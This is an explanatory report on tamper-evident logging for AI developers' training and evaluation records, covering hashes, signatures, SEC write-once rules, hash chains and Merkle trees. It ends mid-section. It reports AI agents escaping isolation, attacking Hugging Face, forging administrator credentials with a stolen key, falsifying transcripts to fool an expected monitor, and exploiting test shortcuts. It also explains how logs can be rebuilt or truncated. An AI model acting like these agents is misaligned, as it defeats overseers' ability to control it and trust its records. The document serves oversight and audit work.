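# Tamper-Evident Logging for AI Training and Evaluation Records

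## What would it mean for an AI developer's records to be verifiably unaltered?

Tamper-evident logging is a way of keeping records that lets anyone who checks them detect later changes. Stockbrokers and the organisations that issue security certificates to websites already use versions of it. The method has drawn interest in artificial intelligence because developers make and keep the records that support their own safety claims. A company that calls its new model safe enough to release relies on its own training logs, test results and records of internal decisions. A reviewer (anyone outside the team that made the records who must judge them, such as an auditor, regulator or independent evaluator) generally sees only what the company hands over.

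Tamper-evidence lets a reviewer detect whether someone changed a record after it was made. A record can pass every check for alteration and still be false or incomplete, so it helps to treat accuracy and completeness as separate questions.

### The records behind a safety claim

Some of the relevant records come from training. A data manifest lists the files that went into a model, so a reviewer can check, for example, whether they included the questions from a later test. The training configuration holds the settings of a run, including what the model was rewarded for. The code version identifies the exact software that ran. Checkpoints are copies of the model saved at intervals, which let someone test what the model was like partway through training.

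These records matter most when something has gone wrong. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, wants investigators of AI misbehaviour to ask whether they can trace it to specific runs of reinforcement learning (training by reward), according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Without the configurations and checkpoints of those runs, investigators would have little evidence to work from.

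Other records come from evaluations, the tests that developers and outsiders run on a model. The main one is the transcript, the full text of what the model received, did and answered, which a person or program uses to derive a score. The record should also include the test conditions. In *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), OpenAI asks evaluators to report the model, its tools and safeguards, its budget, and the harness, which is the software around a model that lets it carry out a task. These details can greatly affect results. When the UK's AI Security Institute raised the budget in a simulated hacking exercise from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), performance improved by up to 59%. Editing only the recorded budget would therefore change what a reader should conclude from the score.

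OpenAI also gives an example of why reviewers need transcripts as well as scores. METR's initial results for GPT-5.4 suggested that the model could complete tasks that take a person roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from exploiting shortcuts in the tests, which they could not have learned from the scores alone, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

Finally, the records include approvals and waivers. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards for a model, company leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. A waiver is a decision to proceed despite an unmet requirement. These documents are short, and changing one word or date can make a refusal look like an approval.

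### Who might alter a record, and when

The people and systems able to change a record differ in what they control and in when they would have a reason to act.

- **An employee** might improve a poor result before a deadline or an internal review. Employees usually have access to some files and not others, so a copy in another team's hands may expose the change.
- **The company as a whole** has most reason to act after an accident, a lawsuit or a regulator's letter. It controls every internal copy, every password and every log of who opened what.
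- **A storage vendor**, such as a cloud provider, holds the files for years after the work is over and could change or lose them, by fault or at a customer's request.
- **An intruder** might edit logs to hide a break-in, usually during it or soon after.
- **An AI agent**, meaning a model that works through many steps using software tools, may have access to the very systems that record it, and could interfere while the record is still being written. In July 2026, agents under test at OpenAI escaped their isolation, attacked the AI company Hugging Face and gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters, as OpenAI reported in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

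A safeguard that works against one party may be useless against another. For example, passwords and permissions restrain an employee but not the company that controls them.

### Why a reviewer cannot tell an original from an edited copy

Someone can edit a digital file without leaving the kind of mark that an erasure usually leaves in a paper ledger, and an administrator can set the file's "last modified" date at will. A reviewer who receives a transcript can check it for contradictions, compare it with other documents and interview staff. A reviewer with access to the model can also run the test again, but models often answer the same question differently from one run to the next, so a different score does not show that anyone edited the original record.

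In the outside investigation of the July incident, two METR staff members and a contractor from the research group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's premises, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They worked from about 1,300 transcripts and a collection of more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. OpenAI supplied this material and set the dates that the investigation covered, and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure fell outside the scope. When the investigators pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back and gave them a fuller set, though a small fraction of the activity was still missing. METR praised the company's openness, and nothing in its account suggests that OpenAI edited a transcript. Still, the findings depend on the faithfulness of copies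 provided by the company under investigation.

One way to avoid this problem is for the reviewer to produce the record. In a pilot reported in August 2026, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested Google's model Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite inside a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer that keeps its contents confidential even from the machine's owner. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that both sides approved the code beforehand, Google's model and AVERI's questions entered the enclave encrypted, and only AVERI decrypted and graded its run. An evaluator that does the grading doesn't need to check whether the developer changed the grades. But the pilot was a single test of a finished model, whereas developers create training configurations, checkpoints and approvals internally over months, with no outsider present.

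For most records, then, the complaint in Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* stands: the public is "at the mercy of a private company grading its own homework." With tamper-evident logs, the company would still evaluate its own models, but an outsider could verify that the results hadn't been changed since the company first recorded them.

### Six properties of a trustworthy record

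A reliable record has several separate properties, and a technique that secures one of them may do nothing for the rest. Being unaltered is only one of these properties, though people often use "unaltered" to mean "reliable". Suppose that on 3 March a developer puts 200 dangerous requests to a model, the model complies with 3 of them, and the developer releases the model a week later.

| Property | Meaning | Example |
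|---|---|---|
| Integrity | The entry has not changed since someone recorded it | The log read "3" in March and still reads "3" in October |
| Order | The entries stand in the sequence in which the events happened | The test result comes before the approval to release |
| Date | The entry existed at the time it bears | The result dated 3 March existed on 3 March |
| Authorship | The named person or system made the entry | The head of safety signed the approval, and not someone using that person's account |
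| Truth at the moment of entry | The entry was correct when someone made it | The model really did comply with 3 requests, and the scoring program did not miss a fourth |
| Completeness | The log holds every event that belongs in it | The developer ran the test once, rather than five times with four runs unlogged |

A log can have some of these properties without the others. A developer could write a whole month's log in one afternoon, with the entries in the right order but false dates. The July incident shows the difference between integrity and truth, the two that people most easily confuse. The agents wrongly believed that the scoring program would read their transcripts for signs of cheating, so they looked for ways to falsify them. In roughly 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated, they had made it appear in some places that they had run one command when they had run another, though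 always on a small scale. Those passages were false from the start, so a perfect tamper-evident log would have preserved them unchanged. Completeness is a different problem, because a reviewer cannot inspect an entry that does not exist.

### Preventing a change and detecting one

A developer can protect the integrity of its records by preventing changes or by making changes detectable. It can prevent changes by limiting who can open a file or by using write-once storage, where a record can't be overwritten or erased until a set period ends. Making changes detectable works like the seal on a medicine bottle, which is easy to break but hard to put back.

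Controls that prevent changes to records depend on whoever runs them. They are reasonable protection against an employee or an intruder, but weak against a company that owns both the controls and the records. Detecting changes can work even against the owner, provided that the means of checking are outside the owner's control. But detection only works if someone checks, and it shows that a record has changed without recovering the original.

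### Hashes

The basic tool for detecting changes is the hash, a short, fixed-length fingerprint of a piece of data. A hash function is a public procedure for computing a hash from a file of any size. A widely used one, SHA-256, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, and anyone with the file can compute it.

The test score above could be stored in a file that contains only the character 3, and someone could then change the 3 to a 2.

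| Contents of the file | SHA-256 hash (first 16 of 64 characters) |
|---|---|
| 3 | 4e07408562bedb8b |
| 2 | d4735e3a265e16ee |

Changing one digit in a file produces a hash with no visible relation to the original hash, even if the file is a million-page transcript. A reviewer who has the original hash can therefore hash the file they received and check whether the two hashes match.

An edited record passes this check only if it has the same hash as the original. For SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to make one that is better than trial and error, which would take around 2<sup>256</sup> attempts. A developer who plans the fraud in advance can draft many versions of a good result and many of a bad one, look for a good and a bad version with the same hash, and later show whichever suits. This takes fewer attempts, around 2<sup>128</sup>, but that is still far beyond any computer. Researchers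 have found different files with the same hash for the older functions MD5 and SHA-1, so those are no longer fit for this purpose.

A hash also lets a developer commit to a record without disclosing it, because nobody can work backwards from the hash to the file unless the file's contents are easy to guess. Anyone who saw the first hash in the table could hash each of the ten digits, look for a match, and discover the 3. The usual remedy is to add a long random number to the record before hashing it, and to reveal that number only when the record is to be checked.

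### Digital signatures

A digital signature shows who made a record, which a hash alone can't do because anyone can compute one. The signer holds two linked numbers, a secret key and a public key that anyone may have. Software hashes the record and combines the hash with the secret key to produce the signature. Anyone with the public key can then check that the signature matches both the record and the key. If someone changes even one digit of the record, the check fails, and they can't feasibly produce a new signature that passes without the secret key.

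A signature check shows that someone with the secret key signed exactly this content. It does not show when they signed it, since the signer can write any date into the record. The signer may also have stolen the key. According to OpenAI, agents in the July incident obtained the signing key of an internal software service and used it to forge administrator credentials.

Signatures also depend on mathematical problems staying hard. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers with results from an internal version of its Claude model. One describes new ways a future quantum computer could attack ML-DSA, a signature standard meant to withstand such computers, while the other three support the security of methods in the same family (Martin, *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, 2026). Two days later US security agencies announced that AI companies had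 disclosed discoveries that affect some cryptography now in use but do not pose "an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). The US standards body, NIST (2026), remains confident in its quantum-resistant standards and wants organisations to adopt them faster. Matishak and Martin give 2031 as the US government's deadline for moving signatures on its most important systems to these standards.

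If a signature method fails in ten years, a forger could then produce an approval dated 2026 with a valid signature, and a reviewer would need other evidence that the genuine approval is older.

### Why a hash beside the record proves nothing

If the developer keeps the score file and its hash in the same folder, an employee who changes a score from 3 to 2 can compute a new hash in a fraction of a second and save it over the old one. The file and hash will still match, so a reviewer who compares them will not detect the change. Signing does not help if the employee also has the key, because they can sign the new version as well.

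Comparing a file's current hash with its original hash reliably reveals changes only if whoever alters the file cannot also alter the original hash. A colleague in another department may be able to protect the hash from a single employee, but an outsider has to hold it to protect it from the company as a whole. If a regulator received the hash on 3 March and the company edited the file in October, the edited file will not match that hash. If the company signed the hash before sending it, the regulator can also prove that it came from the company, which could not plausibly disown it.

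When the developer sends a hash to an outsider matters as much as how independent that outsider is. An edit that the developer makes before sending the hash leaves no trace, so a hash sent within minutes of a test is much stronger evidence than one sent with the final report. A large training run may generate millions of entries, too many to send one by one. Hash chains and Merkle trees tie many entries to a single value, so the outsider only has to hold a few dozen characters.

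## What does SEC Rule 17a-4 require, and how well has write-once storage worked?

US securities regulators first tried to prevent changes to electronic records rather than detect them. In 1997 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the stock markets and the firms that trade on them, let those firms keep their records electronically if nobody could overwrite or erase them. This condition, in paragraph (f) of SEC Rule 17a-4, required write-once storage. Such storage is now optional, but nearly three decades of use have shown what it can protect and how it fails.

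### Who must keep what, and for how long

The rule applies to broker-dealers, which are firms that trade securities for customers or on their own account. The SEC (2022) reported 3,508 of them at the end of 2021. A related rule, 18a-6, covers firms that deal in certain derivatives but are not also broker-dealers.

The eCFR, the US government's online edition of federal regulations, publishes the current rule as *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers*. Firms must keep their basic accounts, such as the daily record of every trade, for at least six years. They must keep a much larger group of records for at least three years, including bank statements, written agreements, internal audit working papers, and all business communications. Communications include internal memoranda and any approvals of outgoing messages. Firms must keep all these records easily accessible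 for the first two years.

Some retention periods start only after a later event. For example, a firm must keep the terms of a customer's account until six years after the account closes, so nobody knows the end date when the record is made. A firm must keep its corporate charter and minute books for as long as it exists.

These retention periods apply to both paper and computer files. Paragraph (f) sets extra conditions for firms that keep records electronically or on microfilm.

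### From burned disks to software locks

In 1993 SEC staff allowed brokers to keep records on write-once optical disks, which stored them in a "non-rewriteable, non-erasable format", according to a notice published by FINRA, the industry's self-regulatory body. In 1997 the SEC wrote that permission into Rule 17a-4, along with an earlier one for microfiche, according to a second FINRA notice. The SEC's release that year described how a laser burned a pattern into the disk. The disk's material prevented anyone from rewriting it, though someone could still lose or smash it.

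At the time, the industry's trade association estimated that optical storage could save firms as much as $158.75 million if 500 of them adopted it, according to the GAO, the US Congress's audit office. But *SEC rule changes*, in the trade magazine KMWorld, warned of a relatively high initial investment in equipment, scanning and training.

In 2003 the SEC issued an interpretation that made the rule less dependent on optical disks. A firm could use a system that combined hardware and software codes to prevent any change to a record during its retention period. Systems that only lowered the risk of erasure did not qualify. EMC (2003), a storage company promoting its own product, quoted the SEC's examples of what fell short: "authentication and approval policies, passwords or other extrinsic security controls". A password only limits who can erase a file, while a write-once system has to prevent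 anyone from erasing it.

The SEC went further in 2019 and accepted software alone. Firms can therefore use erasable storage if control codes prevent changes for the retention period, as the records consultancy Cohasset notes in its *Compliance Assessment Report* (2024). "Write-once" used to describe a physical property of a disk, but it now usually describes how software behaves, which depends on the software's settings and who can change them.

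### What paragraph (f) requires today

Write-once storage has been optional for US brokers since 3 January 2023, when amendments the SEC had adopted the previous autumn took effect, though people still often describe it as compulsory. Brokers had until 3 May 2023 to comply with the amended rule as a whole, but SEC staff (2023) confirmed that firms could switch to the new alternative from January.

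The alternative is an audit trail, a time-stamped history of each record. It must include every modification and deletion, the date and time of each action, the person responsible (if there was one), and anything else needed to re-create the original.

Suppose a clerk records a sale of 500 shares, and a colleague later changes the figure to 300. With write-once storage, the original entry stays as it is and the firm stores the correction as a separate record. With an audit trail, the live record reads 300, but the system can still produce the original figure and show who changed it and when. A firm may use one method for some records and the other for the rest.

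The SEC designed the audit trail to protect records as well as write-once storage does. It rejected a looser standard, already used by the futures markets' regulator, that requires firms only to have "appropriate systems and controls". The SEC preferred its own requirement because an examiner can test it by checking whether a firm can produce the original of a record that someone has changed.

Such a test shows that the system can keep a history, but not that the history is protected from editing. An administrator with full control of a database may be able to change both a record and its audit trail. Paragraph (f) does not require an outsider to hold a hash of the trail, so an examiner who suspects the administrators has nothing independent to compare the trail with.

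The required audit trail also starts only once a record is final. Some firms told the SEC that they could not always reproduce every version of a record that had changed many times. The SEC replied that the duty covers only the final records that its rules call for. For example, a broker's system may update the day's trading data constantly, but the firm needs an audit trail only for the resulting daily record. Earlier changes can therefore leave no trace, even if the firm follows the rule exactly.

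The remaining conditions cover how records enter the system and how regulators retrieve them. The system must automatically verify that it stores and retains records completely and accurately. Software can do this by comparing the hash of the stored copy with the hash of the original. This check catches a file that arrives damaged or cut short, but not one that nobody sent to the archive.

Firms that choose write-once storage must also run an audit system that accounts for how records, and any changes to them, enter the archive. They must keep its results for as long as the records themselves. Without that system, a write-once archive may hold a perfect copy of a file but not show who put it there. The SEC considered a similar duty for all firms but dropped the idea because an audit trail already captures the same information.

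Every firm needs a backup system, or another arrangement that gives at least as much access to records if the main system fails. The firm must be able to produce any record immediately for examiners from the SEC, the self-regulatory bodies and the states. The system must supply records in both a human-readable form and a common electronic format, since an investigator can't easily search a printed spreadsheet of a million trades.

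Finally, someone must sign an undertaking, a written promise to retrieve the records for regulators if the firm fails to. Before the amendments, the signatory had to be a third party with its own access to the archive. Firms complained that this exposed them to leaks and cyberattacks, and a senior executive may now sign instead, with help from up to two named officers and three specialists. The security company NCC Group objected to the change because the third party gave regulators a way to reach the records without the firm's cooperation. A broker that runs its own servers and has an executive sign can now meet all of paragraph (f) without giving any outsider independent access to its records.

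### How a retention lock works

Write-once storage today is often a retention lock in the cloud. Cloud services store each file as an object, which contains the file and descriptive data such as its name and creation time. A retention lock adds an expiry date to the descriptive data. Until that date passes, the storage software rejects requests to delete or overwrite the object.

Amazon's storage service, S3, applies the lock to individual versions of a file. If someone uploads a different file under the same name, S3 keeps both, and anyone who requests the file by name alone receives the newer one. The original is intact, but a reviewer has to know to request the earlier version.

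S3 offers two lock modes and a separate legal hold, which companies use to preserve evidence for a lawsuit or investigation. The three differ mainly in who can undo them.

| Setting | When it ends | Who can end it early |
|---|---|---|
| Governance mode | On a set date | Any user with a special permission, which the account's administrators can grant |
| Compliance mode | On a set date, which users can postpone but not bring forward | No user, including the account's owner, except by closing the whole account |
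| Legal hold | When someone lifts it | Any user with permission to lift holds |

A company could truthfully describe a file in any of these states as "locked", but only compliance mode seriously hinders the company itself from changing or deleting the file. Anyone with the right permission can bypass governance mode, which makes it much like the passwords that the SEC ruled out in 2003, though it still protects against accidents and most employees. Microsoft and Google offer comparable locks, and their customers can also usually remove a retention policy until someone makes it permanent.

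Every lock with an expiry date also depends on a clock. In the cloud, the provider runs the clock, so a customer cannot release a six-year lock early by changing the date on its own computers. On a firm's own equipment, an administrator who could set the clock forward six years might unlock every record at once, so some products include a separate clock that administrators cannot adjust. If a record's retention period begins with a later event, such as the closing of an account, the record needs a hold or a series of extensions, which people can forget to apply. After the retention period ends, anyone with ordinary access may be able to replace the file, so a reviewer who looks at a six-year record in its seventh year may not be seeing the original.

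### What a reviewer has to trust

A reviewer who receives a copy of a test transcript from an AI developer cannot tell from the copy whether the original was ever locked, because copies of locked and unlocked files are identical. The reviewer needs evidence of which storage mode the developer chose, when it applied the lock, and whether the copy came from the oldest version. The developer can show this by opening the account in front of the reviewer, or the storage provider can confirm it.

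The timing of the lock also matters, as it does when a developer sends a hash to an outsider. If the developer tests a model on 3 March but locks the result on 10 March, the lock is no evidence that the result went unchanged during that week.

The lock is much more credible when an outside provider runs the storage, because the developer would need the provider's help, or a flaw in its software, to change a record in compliance mode. It is weaker on the developer's own machines, since people who control the hardware may be able to bypass the software that enforces it.

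Even in the cloud, the customer controls much of what happens to its records. It decides which files to lock, and it can destroy them all by closing the account. It may also hold the only key to its encrypted files, and if it loses or destroys that key, the provider will be preserving files that nobody can read. All of these actions leave obvious damage, so they are more useful for hiding a record than for passing off a false one.

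Cloud companies told the SEC that their customers control access to the records, and several brokers' groups argued that a provider therefore could not promise to hand them over. The SEC partly agreed, but noted that a provider can still block the customer's access. Under the amended rule, a cloud provider can sign a lighter undertaking, in which it promises to help the SEC get access to the records and not to obstruct it. The SEC also repeated an older FINRA warning about contracts that let a storage company delete a broker's records over unpaid bills. Such terms are inconsistent with the rule, and a provider that acts on them may itself be liable.

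### The J.P. Morgan deletions

The largest risk in practice may be that everyone believes a lock is in place when it isn't. This happened at J.P. Morgan Securities, the broker-dealer arm of JPMorgan Chase.

In 2012 the firm hired a vendor to store its electronic communications. Dale (2023) reported in the trade publication Compliance Week that the vendor claimed its storage met the SEC's rules and that nobody could permanently delete a message within 36 months. The vendor gave FINRA a similar assurance, according to Hampshire (2023) in *Mail disorder*, an article for a rival archiving company.

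Four years later the firm began deleting documents it no longer had to keep, some from the 1970s, according to a law firm's summary on JD Supra. The deletions kept failing. In June 2019, while trying to find out why, employees ran deletion tasks on messages from early 2018. These messages were less than 18 months old, well within the three-year period, but the employees expected the vendor's coding to protect them. NBC Chicago, quoting the SEC's order, reported that the vendor had not applied its default retention settings to one email domain, "Chase", which the retail bank used.

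This time the deletions worked, and the firm permanently lost about 47 million messages from some 8,700 mailboxes, covering 1 January to 23 April 2018, according to an NYU database's summary of the order. The mailboxes included those of up to 7,500 employees who dealt regularly with Chase customers. Messages under legal hold survived.

Nobody noticed the deletions for about four months, until a team gathering records for legal cases found in October 2019 that emails from early 2018 were missing. The firm told the SEC in January 2020. Regulators in at least twelve investigations had asked for messages that the firm could no longer produce. The SEC was running eight of those investigations, and NBC Chicago reported that the firm had told only one of the eight teams that the deletions had affected the records they received. In its order, the SEC called the effect on the investigations "unknown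 – and unknowable".

On 22 June 2023 the SEC censured the firm and fined it $4 million. The firm neither admitted nor denied the findings, according to Financial Planning's *JPMorgan mistakenly deleted 47 million records, SEC alleges*. In 2021 it had paid the SEC $125 million over its failure to save business messages from platforms such as WhatsApp. Write-once storage doesn't prevent that kind of failure, because it protects only the records that a firm saves.

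This case is evidence about how far firms can rely on a vendor's assurances, not about how easy retention locks are to defeat, since nobody broke one. The vendor had reassured both FINRA and the firm, the latter in writing, yet the gap went undiscovered for years. Trying to delete a dummy message from each email domain would probably have exposed it in minutes. The summary on JD Supra similarly advises firms to test their systems before they run any deletion.

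The SEC treated the loss as an accident, but the same gap would have let someone delete messages on purpose. The team in October 2019 was looking for emails from a period when millions had been lost, and a dozen missing messages would have been much harder to notice.

Afterwards, according to Hampshire, the firm introduced its own 36-month retention coding and began to require a senior officer's approval for deletions. Requiring approval is sensible, but it is one of the "extrinsic" controls that the SEC had refused to count as write-once storage twenty years earlier. The coding helps more, because the firm no longer depends on a vendor's settings.

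### What write-once copies cost, and why the SEC kept the option

The industry had once expected write-once storage to save money, but in 2017 five trade associations petitioned the SEC to replace the requirement. They called write-once systems "costly, outmoded, and inefficient storage containers" that firms used only to satisfy the rule. Brokers' working systems change with every trade, while a write-once archive holds snapshots of the data. These snapshots are hard to search and not useful for running the business, so many firms paid for two systems.

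Drawing on the associations' figures, the SEC estimated that a large broker-dealer would spend $10 million to build a write-once system and $1.2 million a year to maintain it. An audit-trail system would cost about a tenth as much, at $1 million and $120,000 a year. This ratio is only a rough guide, because the associations had an interest in a high figure for write-once storage and the audit-trail estimate is a round number. Still, the $4 million that J.P. Morgan Securities paid for losing 47 million messages was less than half the estimated cost of building a write-once system.

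The associations also argued that regulators had little use for the write-once copies. The investment company Fidelity told the SEC that examiners typically asked for customised extracts from the live systems instead. The SEC agreed that this was its staff's normal practice, but said they would ask for the write-once copy if they suspected that someone had altered a record.

That exception answers much of the complaint. A locked copy's main purpose is to settle disputes about the live version, so how often people consult it is a poor measure of its value. An investigator can compare the two and see what changed. A hash held by a regulator would cost far less, but nobody could recover the original from it. However, somebody has to become suspicious before making the comparison, and routine examinations that draw only on live systems give examiners few chances to notice a problem.

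The SEC considered abolishing the write-once option and requiring every firm to keep an audit trail. It decided against this because firms with working write-once systems would have had to replace or upgrade them, and the cost would have fallen hardest on small and medium-sized brokers. It also thought that write-once storage still suited some material. A sent email does not change, so a history of its edits adds little. Older records can stay in their existing archives while a firm moves new ones to an audit-trail system.

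The SEC did not expect any broker-dealer to build a new write-once system. It predicted that about 100 firms would build new audit-trail systems, and thought that most other large brokers already had business systems that could meet the audit-trail standard or be adapted to it. It expected most small brokers to keep using the write-once archives, microfilm or paper they already had.

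## How do hash chains and Merkle trees reveal a change?

Hash chains and Merkle trees combine the hashes of many entries into one short value. Anyone who kept that value can later detect a change to any of those entries, wherever the developer stored them. This works without the lock used in write-once storage, which requires a reviewer to trust whoever sets it.

### A hash chain with four entries

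In a hash chain, each entry comes with a hash that covers both the entry itself and the hash before it:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), entry(i))

Here H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and h(i) is the hash that the system stores with entry i. The first entry has no earlier hash to include, so the designer picks a fixed starting value. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) uses "GENESIS" in a prototype log that records events such as the approval of a language model for deployment.

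The developer in the earlier example, whose model complied with 3 of 200 dangerous requests, has a log with four entries. An employee changes the 3 in entry 2 to a 2 but leaves the stored hashes unchanged. A reviewer then recomputes every hash from the start.

| Entry | Contents | Stored hash | Hash the reviewer computes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 March: test begins, with 200 requests | h(1) | h(1) |
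| 2 | 3 March: model complies with 3 (now "2") | h(2) | x(2), because the entry has changed |
| 3 | 6 March: advisory group recommends release | h(3) | x(3), because x(2) went into it |
| 4 | 10 March: leadership approves release | h(4) | x(4), because x(3) went into it |

The reviewer's results first differ from the stored hashes at entry 2, which shows where the edit is. The employee could replace h(2) with x(2), so that entry 2 matches its hash again. But the system computed h(3) from the old h(2), so entry 3 would then fail the check.

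Deleting, inserting or swapping entries in the middle of the log also breaks the chain. *AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) tested this on a small open-source library that records the steps of AI-assisted work, such as the documents a model retrieved and the conclusion it reached. In 500 random trials each of editing, reordering, deleting and inserting entries, the library detected all 2,000 changes. Any correct hash chain would do the same, as Nakrani points out, so the trials mainly tested the code for mistakes.

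### Rebuilding the chain or cutting off its end

The trials did not include a more careful forger. An employee who changes entry 2 can also replace all the later hashes with x(2), x(3) and x(4), which produces a valid chain for a false history. Nothing in the formula is secret, so anyone who can write to the file can do this. At the speed Nakrani measured for recording, rebuilding a chain of 100,000 entries would take about four seconds.

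Cutting entries off the end is even easier, because the forger doesn't have to compute any hashes. Suppose the released model causes an accident, and an executive wants to hide the approval in entry 4. If someone deletes entry 4 and its hash, the first three entries still form a valid chain, because h(3) doesn't depend on any later entry.

An outsider who had recorded h(4) would catch both forgeries, because the rebuilt chain ends in x(4) and the shortened one ends in h(3). A reviewer without that record has only the log file. Ojewale and colleagues describe their chain as evidence against modification and deletion, and it does expose a careless edit. But their checking program replays the chain from the log file, so a rebuilt chain passes the check just as the original would.

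### Forward-secure logging

Rebuilding a chain is easy because it requires no secret. One defence is to add a secret, then repeatedly replace it and destroy the old one. Schneier and Kelsey's 1998 paper *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* showed how to do this on a machine that only occasionally contacts a trusted one, such as an electronic wallet that sometimes connects to a bank's computer.

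Their method uses a message authentication code, or MAC. This works like a digital signature, except that the same secret key both makes the code and checks it. Leaving out some details, the method has four steps:

1. The logging machine and the trusted machine agree on a first key, A(1).
2. For each entry, the logging machine computes the chain hash h(i) as before. It then uses the current key A(i) to compute a MAC of that hash, and stores this "tag" with the entry.
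3. It hashes the current key to get the next one, so A(i+1) = H(A(i)), and permanently erases the old key.
4. Later, the trusted machine starts from A(1), works out every key in turn and checks the tags.

Suppose an intruder takes over the logging machine after entry 4, when the only key left there is A(5). To change the test result in entry 2 without detection, the intruder would need new tags for entries 2, 3 and 4, and therefore the keys A(2), A(3) and A(4). Each key is computed from the one before it in a way that is infeasible to reverse, so the intruder can't recover those keys from A(5). Entries from before the break-in therefore can't be changed undetected, which is why cryptographers call such a log "forward-secure".

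AI agents like those that gained administrator access to OpenAI's research cluster in July 2026 would be unable to secretly alter what a forward-secure machine had recorded before they took control of it.

Schneier and Kelsey also encrypt each entry with its own key, which the machine derives from A(i) and the type of entry. The trusted machine can give a reviewer the keys for certain types of entry. The reviewer can then read only those entries and cannot change them undetected.

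The protection covers only entries made before the intruder gains control, because after that the machine will record whatever the intruder wants. An intruder could leave the old entries alone and keep adding innocent-looking ones. They could also stage a fake attack hours after the real one to mislead investigators about when the attack happened. They can delete old entries, but the trusted machine will detect the gap when it next checks the log.

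The method was meant for machines that are often offline. For a machine with a fast, reliable and constant connection, Schneier and Kelsey advise sending every entry to the trusted machine immediately. AI developers' data centres usually have such connections. A developer that does not want to send confidential entries to an outsider could send the hashes of those entries instead.

Forward-secure logging also does little to stop the machine's owner from altering the log. Every later key can be computed from A(1), so a developer that kept a copy of A(1) could change entry 2 long afterward, recompute the keys and produce correct tags for the whole log. Having a regulator choose A(1) wouldn't help much, because the logging machine needs the key to start, and the developer could copy it from the machine's memory. Sealed hardware would make copying harder, but the regulator would still hold the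 same key and could forge entries too, so the tags could not settle a dispute between the two.

### From chains to trees

A plain hash chain is also inconvenient to check. To prove that entry 2 belongs to a chain ending in h(4), the developer has to supply entries 3 and 4 as well, because the reviewer needs them to compute h(3) and h(4). In a log with millions of entries, this means sending a great deal of data and disclosing unrelated records.

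*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) solves this problem with a Merkle tree, which hashes entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one hash is left. For a log of 80 million events, proving that a random event was in the log took about 800 megabytes with a hash chain and about 3 kilobytes with their tree.

Merkle trees were already a well-known way to summarise a fixed set of data. The new part was an efficient way to prove that one version of a growing log extends an earlier version, even if the log's operator is dishonest. Without such a proof, an operator who can sign a new summary every day could sign summaries of contradictory histories.

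Four years later Laurie, Langley and Kasper (2013), in *Certificate Transparency*, adopted essentially the same tree for public logs of websites' security certificates. Their specification, known as RFC 6962, is a common model for newer logs, although the IETF's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* has formally replaced it. (The IETF, or Internet Engineering Task Force, publishes technical standards for the internet.) RFC 6962 uses two formulas:

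- **For an entry (a "leaf" of the tree):** SHA-256(0x00 || entry)
- **For a pair of hashes (a "node"):** SHA-256(0x01 || left hash || right hash)

The symbol || means joining the pieces end to end, and the single bytes 0x00 and 0x01 mark whether a hash is for an entry or a node. Without these markers, someone could join the two hashes below a node and pass the result off as an entry, because it would have the same hash as the node.

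### A tree with seven entries

Suppose the developer adds three entries to its log: the model's release on 10 March, the start of a second test on 24 March, and that test's result. T(4) denotes the hash of entry 4 alone, and T(1–4) denotes the hash covering entries 1 to 4.

| Level | Hashes |
|---|---|
| Top | T(1–7), made from T(1–4) and T(5–7) |
| Third | T(1–4), made from T(1–2) and T(3–4); T(5–7), made from T(5–6) and T(7) |
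| Second | T(1–2), T(3–4) and T(5–6), each made from the two leaves it covers |
| Leaves | T(1), T(2), T(3), T(4), T(5), T(6), T(7) |

Seven entries do not divide evenly into pairs, so RFC 6962 has a rule for the shape of the tree. The left branch takes the largest power of two smaller than the total, here four, and the right branch takes the rest. The same rule applies within each branch. Entry 7 has no partner yet, so its hash joins the tree one level higher. Because the number of entries determines the tree's shape, two people with the same entries compute the same top hash.

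The developer signs the top hash together with the number of entries. This signed statement, called the tree head, plays the same role as the last hash of a chain. A change to any entry changes every hash above it, including the top hash.

Once a branch is full, its hash never changes. The hash T(1–4) will be the same when the log has a million entries. Crosby and Wallach point out that a log can therefore write its finished hashes to write-once storage as it grows.

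### Proving that an entry is in the log

Suppose a reviewer holds the tree head for the seven entries and wants to know whether the approval in entry 4 is really in the log. The developer supplies the approval and an inclusion proof, which here consists of three hashes: T(3), T(1–2) and T(5–7). The reviewer then does the following:

1. Hash the approval to get T(4).
2. Combine T(3) with T(4) to get T(3–4).
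3. Combine T(1–2) with T(3–4) to get T(1–4).
4. Combine T(1–4) with T(5–7) to get T(1–7), and compare it with the tree head.

If the hashes match, this exact approval is entry 4 of the log. If the developer had changed even one word, step 1 would have given a different T(4), and every later step would also have given a different hash. To hide the change, the developer would have to make up other hashes that still produced the same T(1–7), which is as hard as finding a different file with a given SHA-256 hash.

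The reviewer learns nothing about the other six entries except their hashes, provided that each entry includes a long random number to prevent guessing.

### Proving that earlier entries have not changed

An inclusion proof concerns one entry in one version of the log, whereas a consistency proof compares two versions. Suppose a regulator received a tree head on 6 March, when the log had three entries, and receives another when it has seven. A consistency proof lets the regulator check whether the first three entries are still the same without reading them.

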